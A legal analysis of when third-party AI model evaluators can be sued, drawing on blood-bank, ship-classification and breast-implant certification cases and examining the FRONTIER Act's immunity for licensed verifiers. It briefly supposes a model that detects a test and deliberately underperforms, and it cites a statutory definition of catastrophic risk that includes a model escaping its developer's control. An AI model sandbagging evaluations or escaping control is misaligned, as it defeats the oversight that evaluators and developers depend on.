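The association told the New Jersey court that it should owe no duty to a private person because it had played a large part in making public policy. The majority concluded that it did owe a duty. No statute had created the association, no agency had hired it or delegated authority to it, and it had made its decision in closed meetings that also covered its public image and legal liability. The majority accused the dissent of wanting to give the association "power without responsibility".

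Justice Garibaldi, the lone dissenter, agreed that the association owed patients a duty but would have made it liable only for bad faith. She cited the case of a soldier who caught the virus from a transfusion at a military hospital in December 1983. He sued the United States for adopting screening standards that came from the association and the Food and Drug Administration, and lost because choosing the standards was a policy decision. The association was therefore liable for helping to set standards that the government was not liable for using. An evaluator that helped CAISI write a protocol could likewise be liable when the government is not.

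The majority's reasons apply well to evaluators that work under private agreements or for developers, since those evaluators also have no government mandate. The reasons apply much less well to an evaluator under contract with the government. The majority distinguished a company that had run Atlantic City's airport under a contract with the city, and noted that New Jersey courts had protected a contractor that followed the state transport department's specifications.

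The association's nonprofit status did not give it immunity, because New Jersey's charitable immunity covers only organisations that exist exclusively for charitable, religious, educational or hospital purposes, and the association also promoted its members' business. A research nonprofit without paying members might meet that condition, but the statute does not protect a charity from claims by people outside the group it serves, and the hospital's patients would argue that they were outside that group.

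In the 1996–97 session, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 2101* proposed to shield bodies that write health-care standards from liability unless they acted wilfully, wantonly or with gross negligence.

### Who controlled the product, and what the tester earned

Ship inspectors have done much better in court than the blood banks' association. Shipowners hire classification societies to check that vessels meet the societies' own rules and often international safety rules. In June 1984 the cruise ship *Sundancer* hit a rock off British Columbia, flooded and sank. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had certified it less than two weeks earlier without reporting two holes in an internal wall and missing valves in the waste-water pipes. The owners, who had paid ABS $85,000, sued it for $264 million.

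In *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the Second Circuit ruled against shipowners who had sued the bureau (ABS) over its certification of their ship. A Bahamian statute protected ABS from liability for the safety certificates it had issued in good faith on behalf of the Bahamas, where the ship was registered. The statute did not cover a separate certificate that the owners needed for insurance, but the judges held that an owner cannot treat that certificate as a guarantee. They inferred from the small fee that nobody had meant ABS to bear the owners' loss, and they noted that the owners had controlled the ship's conversion and maintenance. They compared the owners to a truck owner who neglects his brakes and then sues the inspection service for passing the truck.

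They also said that an injured stranger who had relied on the certificate would be in a different position. Spain tested that point after the tanker *Prestige* broke up in November 2002 and spilled millions of gallons of oil near its coast. Spain sued ABS for more than $1 billion, alleging that ABS had recklessly classed the tanker as fit to carry fuel. In *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al* (2010), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that ABS owed Spain no duty, even to avoid recklessness. Spain had not looked at the certificates before the spill, and ABS had printed on them that it made no promises to third parties. The judge also worried that liability would relieve shipowners of their own duty to keep ships safe, and that a society earning less than $100,000 for a survey could face limitless claims.

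In *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the Second Circuit upheld the ruling for the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) because Spain had too little evidence of recklessness. The court declined to decide whether a classification society can owe a duty to third parties. Spain had conceded that societies should not be liable to third parties for mere negligence, which the hospital's patients would not concede.

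The argument about fees is good against a customer, who agreed to the price and could have paid more for a guarantee, but it is much weaker against a stranger. A small fee does not excuse a mechanic who charges $50 to check a school bus's brakes if the brakes then fail. Still, courts sometimes accept the argument against strangers. In 1990 New York's highest court rejected a commercial tenant's claim against the companies that looked after its building's sprinklers and fire alarm, partly because they had priced their services on the understanding that the building's owner bore the risk. The tenant was suing over damaged stock, and a court might hesitate to apply the same reasoning to injured patients.

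The better argument for evaluators is that they don't control the model. The developer decides what safeguards to build, when to release the model, whom to sell it to and whether to withdraw it, and CAISI's contractor decides none of this. But when a court rules for a ship inspector, someone else is still clearly liable, because maritime law has long made the shipowner responsible for the ship's seaworthiness. No equally settled rule makes an AI developer responsible for what criminals do with its model. If a court excuses the evaluator because the developer is in charge, and then excuses the developer because the criminals were to blame, the patients may get nothing.

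### Signs that a careful inspector would notice

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone until investigators discovered the fraud in 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP for the European safety mark, which let the company sell the implants in more than 60 countries. TÜV said PIP had deceived it. A German patient sued, and the EU Court of Justice had to decide what European law required of a certifier.

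The court ruled in 2017 that a certifier has no general duty to monitor a manufacturer but must take all necessary steps once there are signs that a device may break the rules, according to *Dispositif médical non conforme* (Wery, 2017). The court left the conditions of liability to national law, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim.

French courts reached a different result. In October 2018 France's highest court overturned a 2015 appeal ruling that had cleared TÜV, Reuters reported. In February 2021 judges in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV should have noticed that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). They awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, about €40 million in all.

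The highest court confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023. In two rulings in 2024, it held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections that the circumstances called for, according to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025). The earlier payments were advances, made while doctors assessed the women's condition. On 29 January 2026, the commercial court in Toulon ordered the first final awards, of between €6,000 and €47,000 for each of 371 women, the news agency EFE reported. Their lawyer expects more such rulings over the next two years.

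None of this binds American courts, but the French reasoning is easy to apply to AI evaluators. The French judges did not excuse TÜV for being deceived, because they thought the purchase records would have exposed the deception. Similarly, an AI evaluator does not have to suspect every developer of cheating, but it may have to react if the model it received behaves differently from the one on sale, or if the model's notes show that it has detected the test and is deliberately underperforming.

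Spain also had evidence of warning signs. An ABS subsidiary had used software to predict where the structure of two tankers built to the same plans as the *Prestige* would weaken, but nobody told the inspectors who surveyed the *Prestige*. The Second Circuit did not consider this reckless, because a ship's wear depends on where it sails and what it carries. In 2000, ABS had also called for stricter inspections of old tankers without adopting all of them itself. The court held that proposing a reform does not prove that it is reckless not to adopt it.

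Evaluators produce the same kinds of evidence when they test several models built on the same base and publish papers urging longer test runs and better tools. This evidence would help patients who claimed only negligence much more than it helped Spain, because they would need to show only that a reasonable tester would have acted on it.

### Whether a correct report would have changed anything

A certifier's mistake is easiest to connect to an injury when the product cannot reach anyone without the certifier's approval. PIP needed the CE mark to sell its breast implants in Europe, and the *Sundancer*'s owners would have had to repair the holes before ABS classed the ship. But developers can release a model whatever CAISI's evaluators find.

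The blood banks' association also lacked formal power over its members, who could operate without its accreditation, though with difficulty. To show that a recommendation from the association would still have mattered, Snyder's lawyers questioned the blood bank's executive director and its medical director. Both testified that they would have adopted a screening test if the association had recommended one. The jury could then find that the test would have caught the infected unit.

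The patients' lawyers would ask the developer's executives the same question. Most large developers have published policies saying what they will do when a model crosses a danger threshold, so an executive would find it awkward to testify that the company would have ignored a bad result. A developer that is also a defendant would often prefer to say that it would have stopped the release, since that shifts the blame to the evaluator. The evaluator's lawyers would then look for times the company had released a model despite a warning.

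They could also argue that delaying this model would not have protected the hospital if the criminals could have done the same damage with a rival's. The developer may also have changed the model after the test. UL made a similar argument in Hempstead's case, blaming the explosion on poor welding at the factory rather than the design it had approved. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so a dated report that identifies the exact version tested gives the evaluator some protection.

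If the patients prove causation, the jury will probably divide the blame, as the New Jersey jury did. Some states then make each defendant pay only its own share. In others, a defendant with a small share may also have to pay the shares of those who cannot, such as criminals who have disappeared.

### When the developer sues

A developer has contracts with many of its evaluators, and these usually specify what the evaluator must keep secret and how much it pays for a breach. If an evaluator's employee publicly describes the developer's training methods, the developer can sue for breach of confidence, and for misappropriation of trade secrets if it took reasonable steps to protect them. If hackers steal the model from the evaluator's server, the hackers misappropriated it, so to sue the evaluator the developer would have to rely on a security clause in the contract or on a negligence claim.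 Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), an individual is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would protect an embedded assessor who told a state regulator that a developer had lied in a legally required report.

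The statute would not clearly protect an assessor who told CAISI that a model was dangerously good at hacking, because building such a model is not in itself illegal. It refers to individuals, so it may not cover the assessor's employer, and it does not mention breach-of-contract claims. An evaluator should therefore negotiate an explicit right to report dangers to the government. A contracted evaluator that reports to CAISI under an agreement the developer has accepted already has permission and does not need the statute.

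A developer that receives a bad verdict may sue for defamation, which requires a false statement of fact. The closest precedent on ratings is *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999). The Colorado school district had not hired Moody's to rate its new bonds, but Moody's published a comment on them while they were on sale, calling the outlook for the district's debt negative and citing its financial pressures. Buyers cancelled orders, and the district said it had to offer a higher interest rate. The Tenth Circuit held that the First Amendment protected the comment, because phrases like "negative outlook" were too vague to prove false and the district had not identified a specific false fact behind them. The court also rejected the claims for interference with the district's business, because the same protection applied to them.

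That reasoning gives more protection to an evaluator that calls a model's safeguards inadequate than to one that reports that the model completed seven of ten intrusions when it completed two. Precise reports are more useful to CAISI but easier to prove wrong, so evaluators have the least protection when they write the kind of report an agency should want.

A developer that sues a tester over a published number may lose even if the number is false. In a 1984 case over a magazine's review of Bose loudspeakers, the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because Bose had not proved that the reviewer knew his description was false or seriously doubted it. That standard applies when the plaintiff is a public figure. Large AI developers very probably are public figures in any dispute about their models' safety, so a tester that honestly misread its logs should usually win.

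Developers have also failed to make testers change how they work. In *Roofire Alarm Co. v. Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc* (1959), a company that held the licence for a patented fire alarm asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee to decide whether UL was meeting the obligations in its founding documents. UL won, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed in *Roofire Alarm Company v. Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc* (1960).

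A developer that has had to compensate the hospital's patients might try to recover the money from the evaluator that passed its model. The *Sundancer* ruling gives the evaluator a good defense, because the developer built the model and chose to release it. The ruling would not protect an evaluator that had expressly promised to cover such losses, so a small nonprofit should read the indemnity clause before signing.

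### The hospital case

The patients would probably use the reliance condition, which covers reliance by the injured person or by the party that received the service. This is difficult for them because they had never heard of the evaluator, and the evaluator worked for CAISI, not for the developer. They would have to prove either that CAISI relied on the result, for example by not warning the developer or the health agencies, or that the evaluator was also serving the developer. The second argument is reasonable if the evaluator knew that the developer was waiting for the result before releasing the model.

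The evaluator's lawyers would cite the *Prestige* ruling and argue that the patients were strangers to a confidential report. The patients would reply that a test for dangerous hacking ability exists only to protect people like them, whereas a shipowner buys a classification certificate largely to get insurance. A New Jersey court would very likely accept that reply, but California and New York courts might well reject it. In most states the question is open, and the evaluator would have a slightly better than even chance of persuading a court that it owed the patients no duty.

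If a court recognises a duty, the outcome depends on which of the three versions of the facts applies. The evaluator that kept to CAISI's one-hour limit did what it promised, which was only to run CAISI's protocol. It would probably win without needing the Yearsley defence, unless there was evidence in its logs that the model was about to break through when the hour ended and the evaluator told nobody, which would resemble the missing gel in the PIP case.

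The evaluator that chose five tries and basic tools would have to show that a competent tester could have made those choices. Its lawyers would cite what other evaluators did at the time. The Second Circuit gave weight to such evidence in the *Prestige* case, where no other society had been using the software on existing ships, but it added that a common practice can still be dangerous. AI evaluation is so new that there may be no common practice, and the jury would then have to choose between experts.

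The evaluator that skipped the simulated intrusion has little defense against a charge of carelessness, and it told CAISI something misleading. Its best remaining arguments are that it owed the patients no duty and that the developer would have released the model anyway. The developer's executives could easily defeat the second argument by testifying that they would have held the model back.

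## Immunity by statute: the FRONTIER Act and its models

Whether an evaluator owed the hospital's patients anything would depend on the state and on which line of cases the judge preferred. Congress could settle this by statute. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect licensed verifiers from nearly every lawsuit over the largest AI disasters, but from none over smaller ones.

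The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. On 23 July they introduced the part about catastrophic risk as H.R. 9925.

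Under the bill, a developer that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. This would probably cover about five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute for AI Policy. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license each verifier after approving its plan for assessing developers. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

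### Which disasters the immunity covers

Section 5(q) makes a verifier "immune from suit and liability" for all claims for loss arising from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The verifier need only have held its licence at the time of the assessment. It keeps its immunity for earlier work if the Under Secretary later revokes the licence, even for a misleading plan.

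This would be a true immunity under the test in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, because it protects careless verifiers as well as careful ones. A verifier in federal court could therefore appeal immediately if the judge denied immunity. A verifier in state court might have to wait. The Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. Fankell* (1997) that states need not give early appeals to officials who claim federal qualified immunity, and the bill does not require states to give them to verifiers.

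The immunity applies only if the harm fits the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the risk must have been foreseeable. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- helped someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available
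- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

So a careless verifier might have to pay if 40 patients were badly hurt, but not if 60 were. One argument for this is that insurers can cover ordinary claims but not unlimited ones. The litigation would be strange, though, because the verifier's lawyers would try to show that more people had been seriously injured, and the patients' lawyers would try to show that fewer had. The judge might have to decide how many people were seriously injured before knowing whether the verifier should be in court, which undermines a right not to be put through a lawsuit.

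The verifier would also have to argue that the danger it missed was foreseeable. The patients could hardly dispute this, because they would need to prove it to win a negligence claim.

The bill is also unclear about which models the immunity covers. It protects a "frontier model assessed by the IVO", but defines an assessment as a review of the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards, rather than of any particular model. If a developer released a new model four months after its verifier's last report, the verifier would argue that its assessment was continuous and covered the new model, and the patients would argue that it had never looked at the model that hurt them.

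### The one lawsuit that remains

The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act), a 2005 law that protects the makers and distributors of pandemic vaccines and treatments. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly and without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. The definition expressly sets a higher bar than recklessness, so a verifier that suspected its tests were poor and didn't care would still be immune.

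The plaintiff must also prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual "more likely than not." The same standard applies to causation, which is already among the hardest things for the patients to prove.

A verifier that complied with its duties under section 5 and with the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations cannot have committed wilful misconduct "as a matter of law". This protection may be narrower than it seems, because section 5 prohibits knowing misstatements and omissions, and the verifier's lead partner has to certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material. A verifier that lied would therefore be in breach and could not rely on the rule. The rule mostly helps an honest verifier to end a weak case early. It would also protect a verifier that followed official guidance it knew to be out of date, unless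 it had breached some other duty.

Only a federal district court could hear a claim of wilful misconduct. It would apply the law of the state where the misconduct happened, which would often be where the verifier has its office rather than where the patients live. The bill has no equivalent rule for negligence suits. If the patients sued for negligence in state court, the verifier would have to raise its immunity there or find grounds to remove the case to federal court.

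The PREP Act has already produced this problem. In *Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings* (2021), families of nursing home residents who had died of COVID-19 sued two homes for negligence in New Jersey's courts. The Third Circuit sent the cases back to state court because the PREP Act's exclusive federal claim was for wilful misconduct and the families had alleged only negligence. A licensed verifier could try federal-officer removal instead. Its immunity would easily count as a plausible federal defence, but the verifier would still have to show that it was acting under a federal officer. The bill provides little support for that argument, since it authorises the Under Secretary to license verifiers but does not describe them as exercising her authority.

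In a wilful misconduct case, the plaintiff would get no discovery until the judge rules on the verifier's motion to dismiss. So the patients would have to describe deliberate wrongdoing in their complaint before they could see the verifier's emails or test logs. The bill would also exempt assessment reports held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. The developer would have to publish each report, but could redact it to protect trade secrets and security.

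That leaves the verifier's own staff as the most likely source of evidence, and the bill does not protect them if they come forward. The discussion draft did protect whistleblowers, including independent contractors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* suggested restoring that language to support safety reporting. The immunity is another reason to restore it, because without evidence from insiders the exception for wilful misconduct would probably go unenforced.

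### Claims and defendants the clause leaves out

The exception covers only death and serious physical injury. If a verifier deliberately falsified a report and the resulting disaster shut down a power company, the company could not recover its losses from the verifier. A patient with a purely psychological injury could not recover either, but might count towards the threshold of 50, because it refers to "serious injury" and omits "physical".

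The developer would also lose most of its claims against the verifier over a disaster. If it compensated the victims and then sought a contribution from the verifier, its claim would arise from the catastrophe, so the immunity would bar it. The immunity would also bar a claim by an insurer that had paid the developer. The clause covers "all claims", which probably includes claims for breach of contract.

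A developer could still sue over a false alarm. Suppose a verifier misreads its logs and concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It tells the Secretary of Commerce, as the bill would require within 72 hours of that conclusion. The Secretary suspends the model under the emergency powers in section 8, the developer loses sales, and the alarm turns out to be false. Section 5(q) would not apply because no catastrophe has occurred.

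The clause's most serious flaw is that a verifier would be immune if it missed a catastrophe but not if it raised a false alarm. A verifier unsure about a model would therefore have a reason to pass it, especially since the developer pays its fee. Official immunity might protect a verifier's report to the Secretary, as it protected the company in *Murray v. Northrop Grumman* that passed on accusations about two visa holders. But that protection comes from the appeals courts and varies by region. Congress could fix the imbalance by protecting any report that a verifier makes to the government in good faith.

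The immunity may also not cover verifiers' staff, because it belongs to "an IVO", which the bill defines as a licensed organisation. The PREP Act's definition of a protected person expressly includes officials, agents and employees, but the FRONTIER Act does not use that definition. The patients could therefore try suing the lead partner who signed the report. A judge might well read the immunity as covering people who act for the organisation, since it would otherwise be easy to get around, but the bill does not expressly say so.

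Subcontractors' immunity is less certain than that of the verifiers that hire them. A verifier may hire an unlicensed specialist, such as a cybersecurity laboratory, to do part of an assessment. Section 5(d) says that the subcontractor "shall stand in the place of the retaining IVO", which seems to give it the verifier's immunity. But the paragraph's heading refers to passing on obligations, and the rest of the sentence lists duties such as confidentiality. If courts decide that the subcontractor has no immunity, it could be liable for its testing while the verifier that hired it is not.

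The bill also requires a wider group of developers to hire a third party every year to check that they follow their own published safety frameworks. This duty, in section 4(c), applies to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill gives no immunity to these compliance auditors, to the outside testers that developers use to assess risk thresholds, or to evaluators that CAISI hires. After a catastrophe, a compliance auditor may therefore be the only outside reviewer the victims can sue, although its job was narrower than the verifier's.

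A firm might try to avoid this by holding a licence and doing both jobs. Read literally, the clause protects a licensed verifier from every claim about a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, even if the claim does not concern the assessment. The firm could therefore argue that it was immune for a careless compliance audit. It might even claim immunity if thieves stole the model from its servers and used it to cause the catastrophe. The patients would answer that the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of the developer's storage and use of the model, and a judge would probably be reluctant to stretch the immunity that far.

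### The hospital case with a licensed verifier

Suppose the evaluator in the hospital case were a licensed verifier, hired by the developer instead of by CAISI. The attack probably would not count as a catastrophe. Diverted ambulances and cancelled operations might seriously injure a dozen patients, and the damage to the hospital would be far below $1 billion.

The verifier would then face an ordinary negligence suit, and the bill would put it in a worse position than the contracted evaluator. Its federal licence, which is meant to protect the public, and the Under Secretary's reliance on its reports would help the patients show that it owed them a duty of care. Causation would also be easier to show. A developer can ignore CAISI's findings, but under the bill it would have to explain within 14 days how it would fix the problems its verifier had found, and the Secretary could suspend a model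 that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

A larger attack could reach the threshold. If the criminals shut down a chain of hospitals and 80 patients died or were seriously injured, the judge would have to examine how the criminals had used the model. The immunity would apply if the model had attacked the networks on its own, or if it had given the criminals help they could not have found elsewhere in making a cyber weapon. It might not apply if the criminals had directed every step themselves and the model had only explained techniques already on the internet. Property damage could also reach $1 billion. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, cost its parent company about $3 billion, although a court might not count all of its lost business and recovery costs as property damage.

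If the attack did count as a catastrophe, a verifier that followed its approved plan would be immune, even if the plan's one-hour limit had hidden the danger. A verifier that had itself chosen five tries and basic tools would also be immune. Its choice would no longer have to be reasonable, and it would no longer have to show that an official had approved it. The bill would change the most for evaluators who use their own judgment, whom the contractor defences protect least.

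The verifier that skipped the simulated intrusion would probably win too. It could not rely on the compliance rule, because it knew it had left out the test and its lead partner had certified a report with a material omission. But the patients would still have to prove a wrongful purpose. Running out of time is not one, though hiding the omission to keep a client might be. They would also have to show that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit, which is difficult when nobody knew what the missing test would have found. Finally, they would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer or the Secretary would have stopped the model.

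The patients could still sue the developer, because the bill gives developers no immunity. Section 9 bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as independent verification, but it preserves generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence law.

### Losing the licence

The main sanction for a careless verifier would be the loss of its licence. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that has promoted licensed verification, presents revocation as the way to hold verifiers accountable when their work "does not hold up in the field". The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after finding, among other possible grounds, that the verifier's plan was misleading, that the verifier seriously departed from the plan, that it lost its independence or that its methods became obsolete.

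Under one ground for revocation, a verifier loses its licence if the models it verified fail to meet the bill's standard, even if the verifier was not negligent. Its only defence is that it had found the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This defence rewards verifiers for documenting problems, which the immunity does not.

Several things weaken the threat of revocation, however. A disaster would not by itself show that a model had failed the standard, because the standard weighs risks against expected benefits. Someone would also have to investigate, but according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the Under Secretary would have no fixed term and the bill provides no money for the office. With about five customers, the market might support only a handful of verifiers, so revoking one licence could leave a developer with nobody to hire. Accounting regulators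 have faced a similar difficulty since Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large audit firms. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence, but the reports would not themselves add verifiers.

The bill contains fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the rules on verification, but none for verifiers. A knowingly false report would be covered by the existing law against lying to a federal agency. If a verifier was careless but not dishonest, the only penalty would be losing its licence.

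### Support, criticism and prospects

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the bill, three from each party, and its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it the most promising legislative proposal so far for governing risks from the most advanced models.

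The bill's supporters and critics have said little about the immunity. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, on Trahan's website, covers verifiers' licensing, subcontracting and duty to report but omits section 5(q). Neither Fathom's statement welcoming the bill nor the list of gaps in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* mentions it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the displacement of state laws and the lack of protection for whistleblowers.

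Several published criticisms still bear on the immunity. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers have a conflict of interest when they choose their auditors. Immunity for those auditors would make the conflict worse. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, wants truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The bill makes verifiers keep their reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but it doesn't specify how much they must write down as they work. Those notes would be the best evidence of whether an omission was deliberate.

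The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, has warned about industry capturing regulators, and its technologist Miranda Bogen argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. But the group's research also gives a good reason to protect evaluators from some liability. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. If careful verifiers will often be wrong, juries that see only the disaster may mistake an unlucky error for carelessness.

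The July text is unlikely to become law as it stands. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, but Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It would also expand independent verification and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). Fathom had asked for officials to have a similar power.

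Trahan had not published the full revised text by the end of November, so it was unclear whether the immunity would survive. Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The new version could also restore the discussion draft's three-year expiry date for the rules on verifiers, which would make Congress look at how the immunity had worked before renewing it.

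### The pandemic law that the bill copies

The FRONTIER Act borrows much of the PREP Act's language, including the phrase "immune from suit and liability", the exception for wilful misconduct and the early bar on discovery. Congress passed the PREP Act because it worried that companies would not make pandemic vaccines if lawsuits over side effects could ruin them. It reasoned that a vaccine produced quickly helps far more people than it hurts.

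The PREP Act is harsher on plaintiffs in some respects. It requires them to sue in the federal court in Washington, D.C., before a panel of three judges, swear to their complaint and attach a doctor's statement. The FRONTIER Act leaves out these requirements.

However, the PREP Act protects the public in ways that the bill does not. Its immunity starts only when the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares an emergency, or a credible risk of one, and covers only the products and period that the declaration sets. The bill's immunity would apply all the time. The PREP Act also sets up a fund for people seriously injured by a covered product. The fund has paid only a small fraction of COVID-19 claims, and people generally have one year to apply, but under the bill the hospital's patients would have no fund.

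The third difference is that vaccine makers receive immunity for products the government reviews, while the FRONTIER Act would give immunity to the reviewer. The Food and Drug Administration examines the evidence on each product before the public receives it, even in an emergency, so a federal scientist may catch a company's mistake. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would approve the verifier's methods and could order a second assessment, but nobody would routinely check the verifier's conclusions. The argument for protecting the maker of a product therefore does not apply well to the body that decides whether the product is safe.

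It carries over better in one respect, because a cybersecurity firm, like a vaccine maker, could easily find safer business elsewhere.

### A cap instead of an immunity

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the SAFETY Act, part of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, to limit the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism products and services. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines whether its technology works. If the department designates the technology, the company must buy an agreed amount of liability insurance, and its total liability for an act of terrorism cannot exceed that amount. The department cannot require more insurance than the company can buy without unreasonably distorting its own prices. Plaintiffs must sue in federal court and cannot get punitive damages.

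The department can also certify a technology. The seller is then presumed to have the government contractor defence, and plaintiffs can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in applying for certification. The presumption applies even if the customer was a private company. For a tester, the presumption would avoid most of the difficulty with the Boyle defence, including doubts over whether it covers services and civilian agencies.

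This arrangement fits evaluators better than the PREP Act does. The patients would have some money to claim, even if the verifier was only careless. An insurer would have a reason to check the verifier's work before covering it. Before taking the job, the verifier would know the most it could lose. The main drawback is that victims of the worst disasters would have to share a fund far smaller than their losses.

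Some evaluators might already be able to use the SAFETY Act. It covers services as well as equipment, and testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons could count as a way to prevent terrorism. The statute defines terrorism as an unlawful act that uses methods intended to cause mass harm, and it does not mention a political motive. But the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether an event qualifies, and an attack on a hospital for ransom might not.

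That uncertainty has come up in litigation. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM Resorts sued more than 1,000 victims. It argued that the SAFETY Act protected it because the department had certified the services of the security firm it had hired for the concert. MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million before any court ruled on the argument. A developer could similarly claim to share its verifier's protection. The FRONTIER Act gives little basis for that claim because its immunity covers only verifiers, but Congress could expressly rule the claim out.

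### Insurance in Europe, certification in California

The European Union gives certifiers no immunity. Article 31 of its AI Act requires notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems, to carry appropriate liability insurance for that work. This applies unless a member state takes on the liability under its own law or does the assessments itself. A notified body also remains fully responsible for work it gives to subcontractors. The Act sets no minimum sum for the insurance, and national law determines when a certifier is liable.

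Such a rule already applied when TÜV Rheinland approved the breast implants at the center of the PIP scandal, because the European directive on medical devices required certifiers to have liability insurance. Insurance made victims more likely to be paid if they won, but it did not settle whether TÜV owed them anything, and French and German judges reached different answers.

Article 31 would not help much with models like the one in the hospital case, either. Notified bodies assess particular high-risk uses, such as some biometric systems, and AI inside regulated products. The European Commission evaluates the most capable general-purpose models and can appoint independent experts to help. Those experts are the closest counterpart to CAISI's contractors, but the insurance duty does not apply to them.

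California has considered protecting the developers instead. In 2025 Fathom was promoting voluntary panels that would test and certify AI models, and companies that proved they met the safety standards would get some legal immunity, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, was one such proposal.

If a law shielded only the developer, the hospital's patients could not easily sue it and would have more reason to sue the panel that had certified it. The FRONTIER Act instead shields the verifier and leaves the developer exposed. That is the better choice, because the developer controls the model, earns the profits and can afford to pay. Protecting both would leave victims able to sue only the criminals.

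Immunity granted by one state also may not protect a verifier in another state's courts. If a California verifier's mistake led to injuries in an Ohio hospital, an Ohio court might apply Ohio's negligence law and ignore any protection California had given the verifier. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would bind every state's courts. The July version would not necessarily displace a state certification scheme, because section 9 bars new obligations on developers and a voluntary scheme imposes none. Virginia has also passed a law about independent verifiers, but it imposes no requirements, according to DLA Piper.

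### What happens to care when nobody can sue

The argument over these legal protections is about whether people do worse work when they cannot be sued. Nobody has studied this question in AI evaluators, but economists have studied it in doctors, and accounting researchers have studied it in auditors.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared patients who could sue over negligent treatment with patients who could not. Under a 1950 Supreme Court ruling, active-duty service members could not sue over treatment in American military hospitals. Their family members treated in the same hospitals could sue, and so could anyone treated in a civilian hospital. Comparing these groups alone could mislead, because soldiers are generally young and fit and can influence where they go for care. Frakes and Gruber therefore also looked at places where the military had closed a base hospital,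 which forced service members into civilian hospitals where they could sue.

"Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity" found suggestive evidence that military doctors' immunity from suits by service members reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This fits the theory that fear of lawsuits makes doctors order unnecessary tests. Congress has since let service members file claims for compensation with the military, though still not in court.

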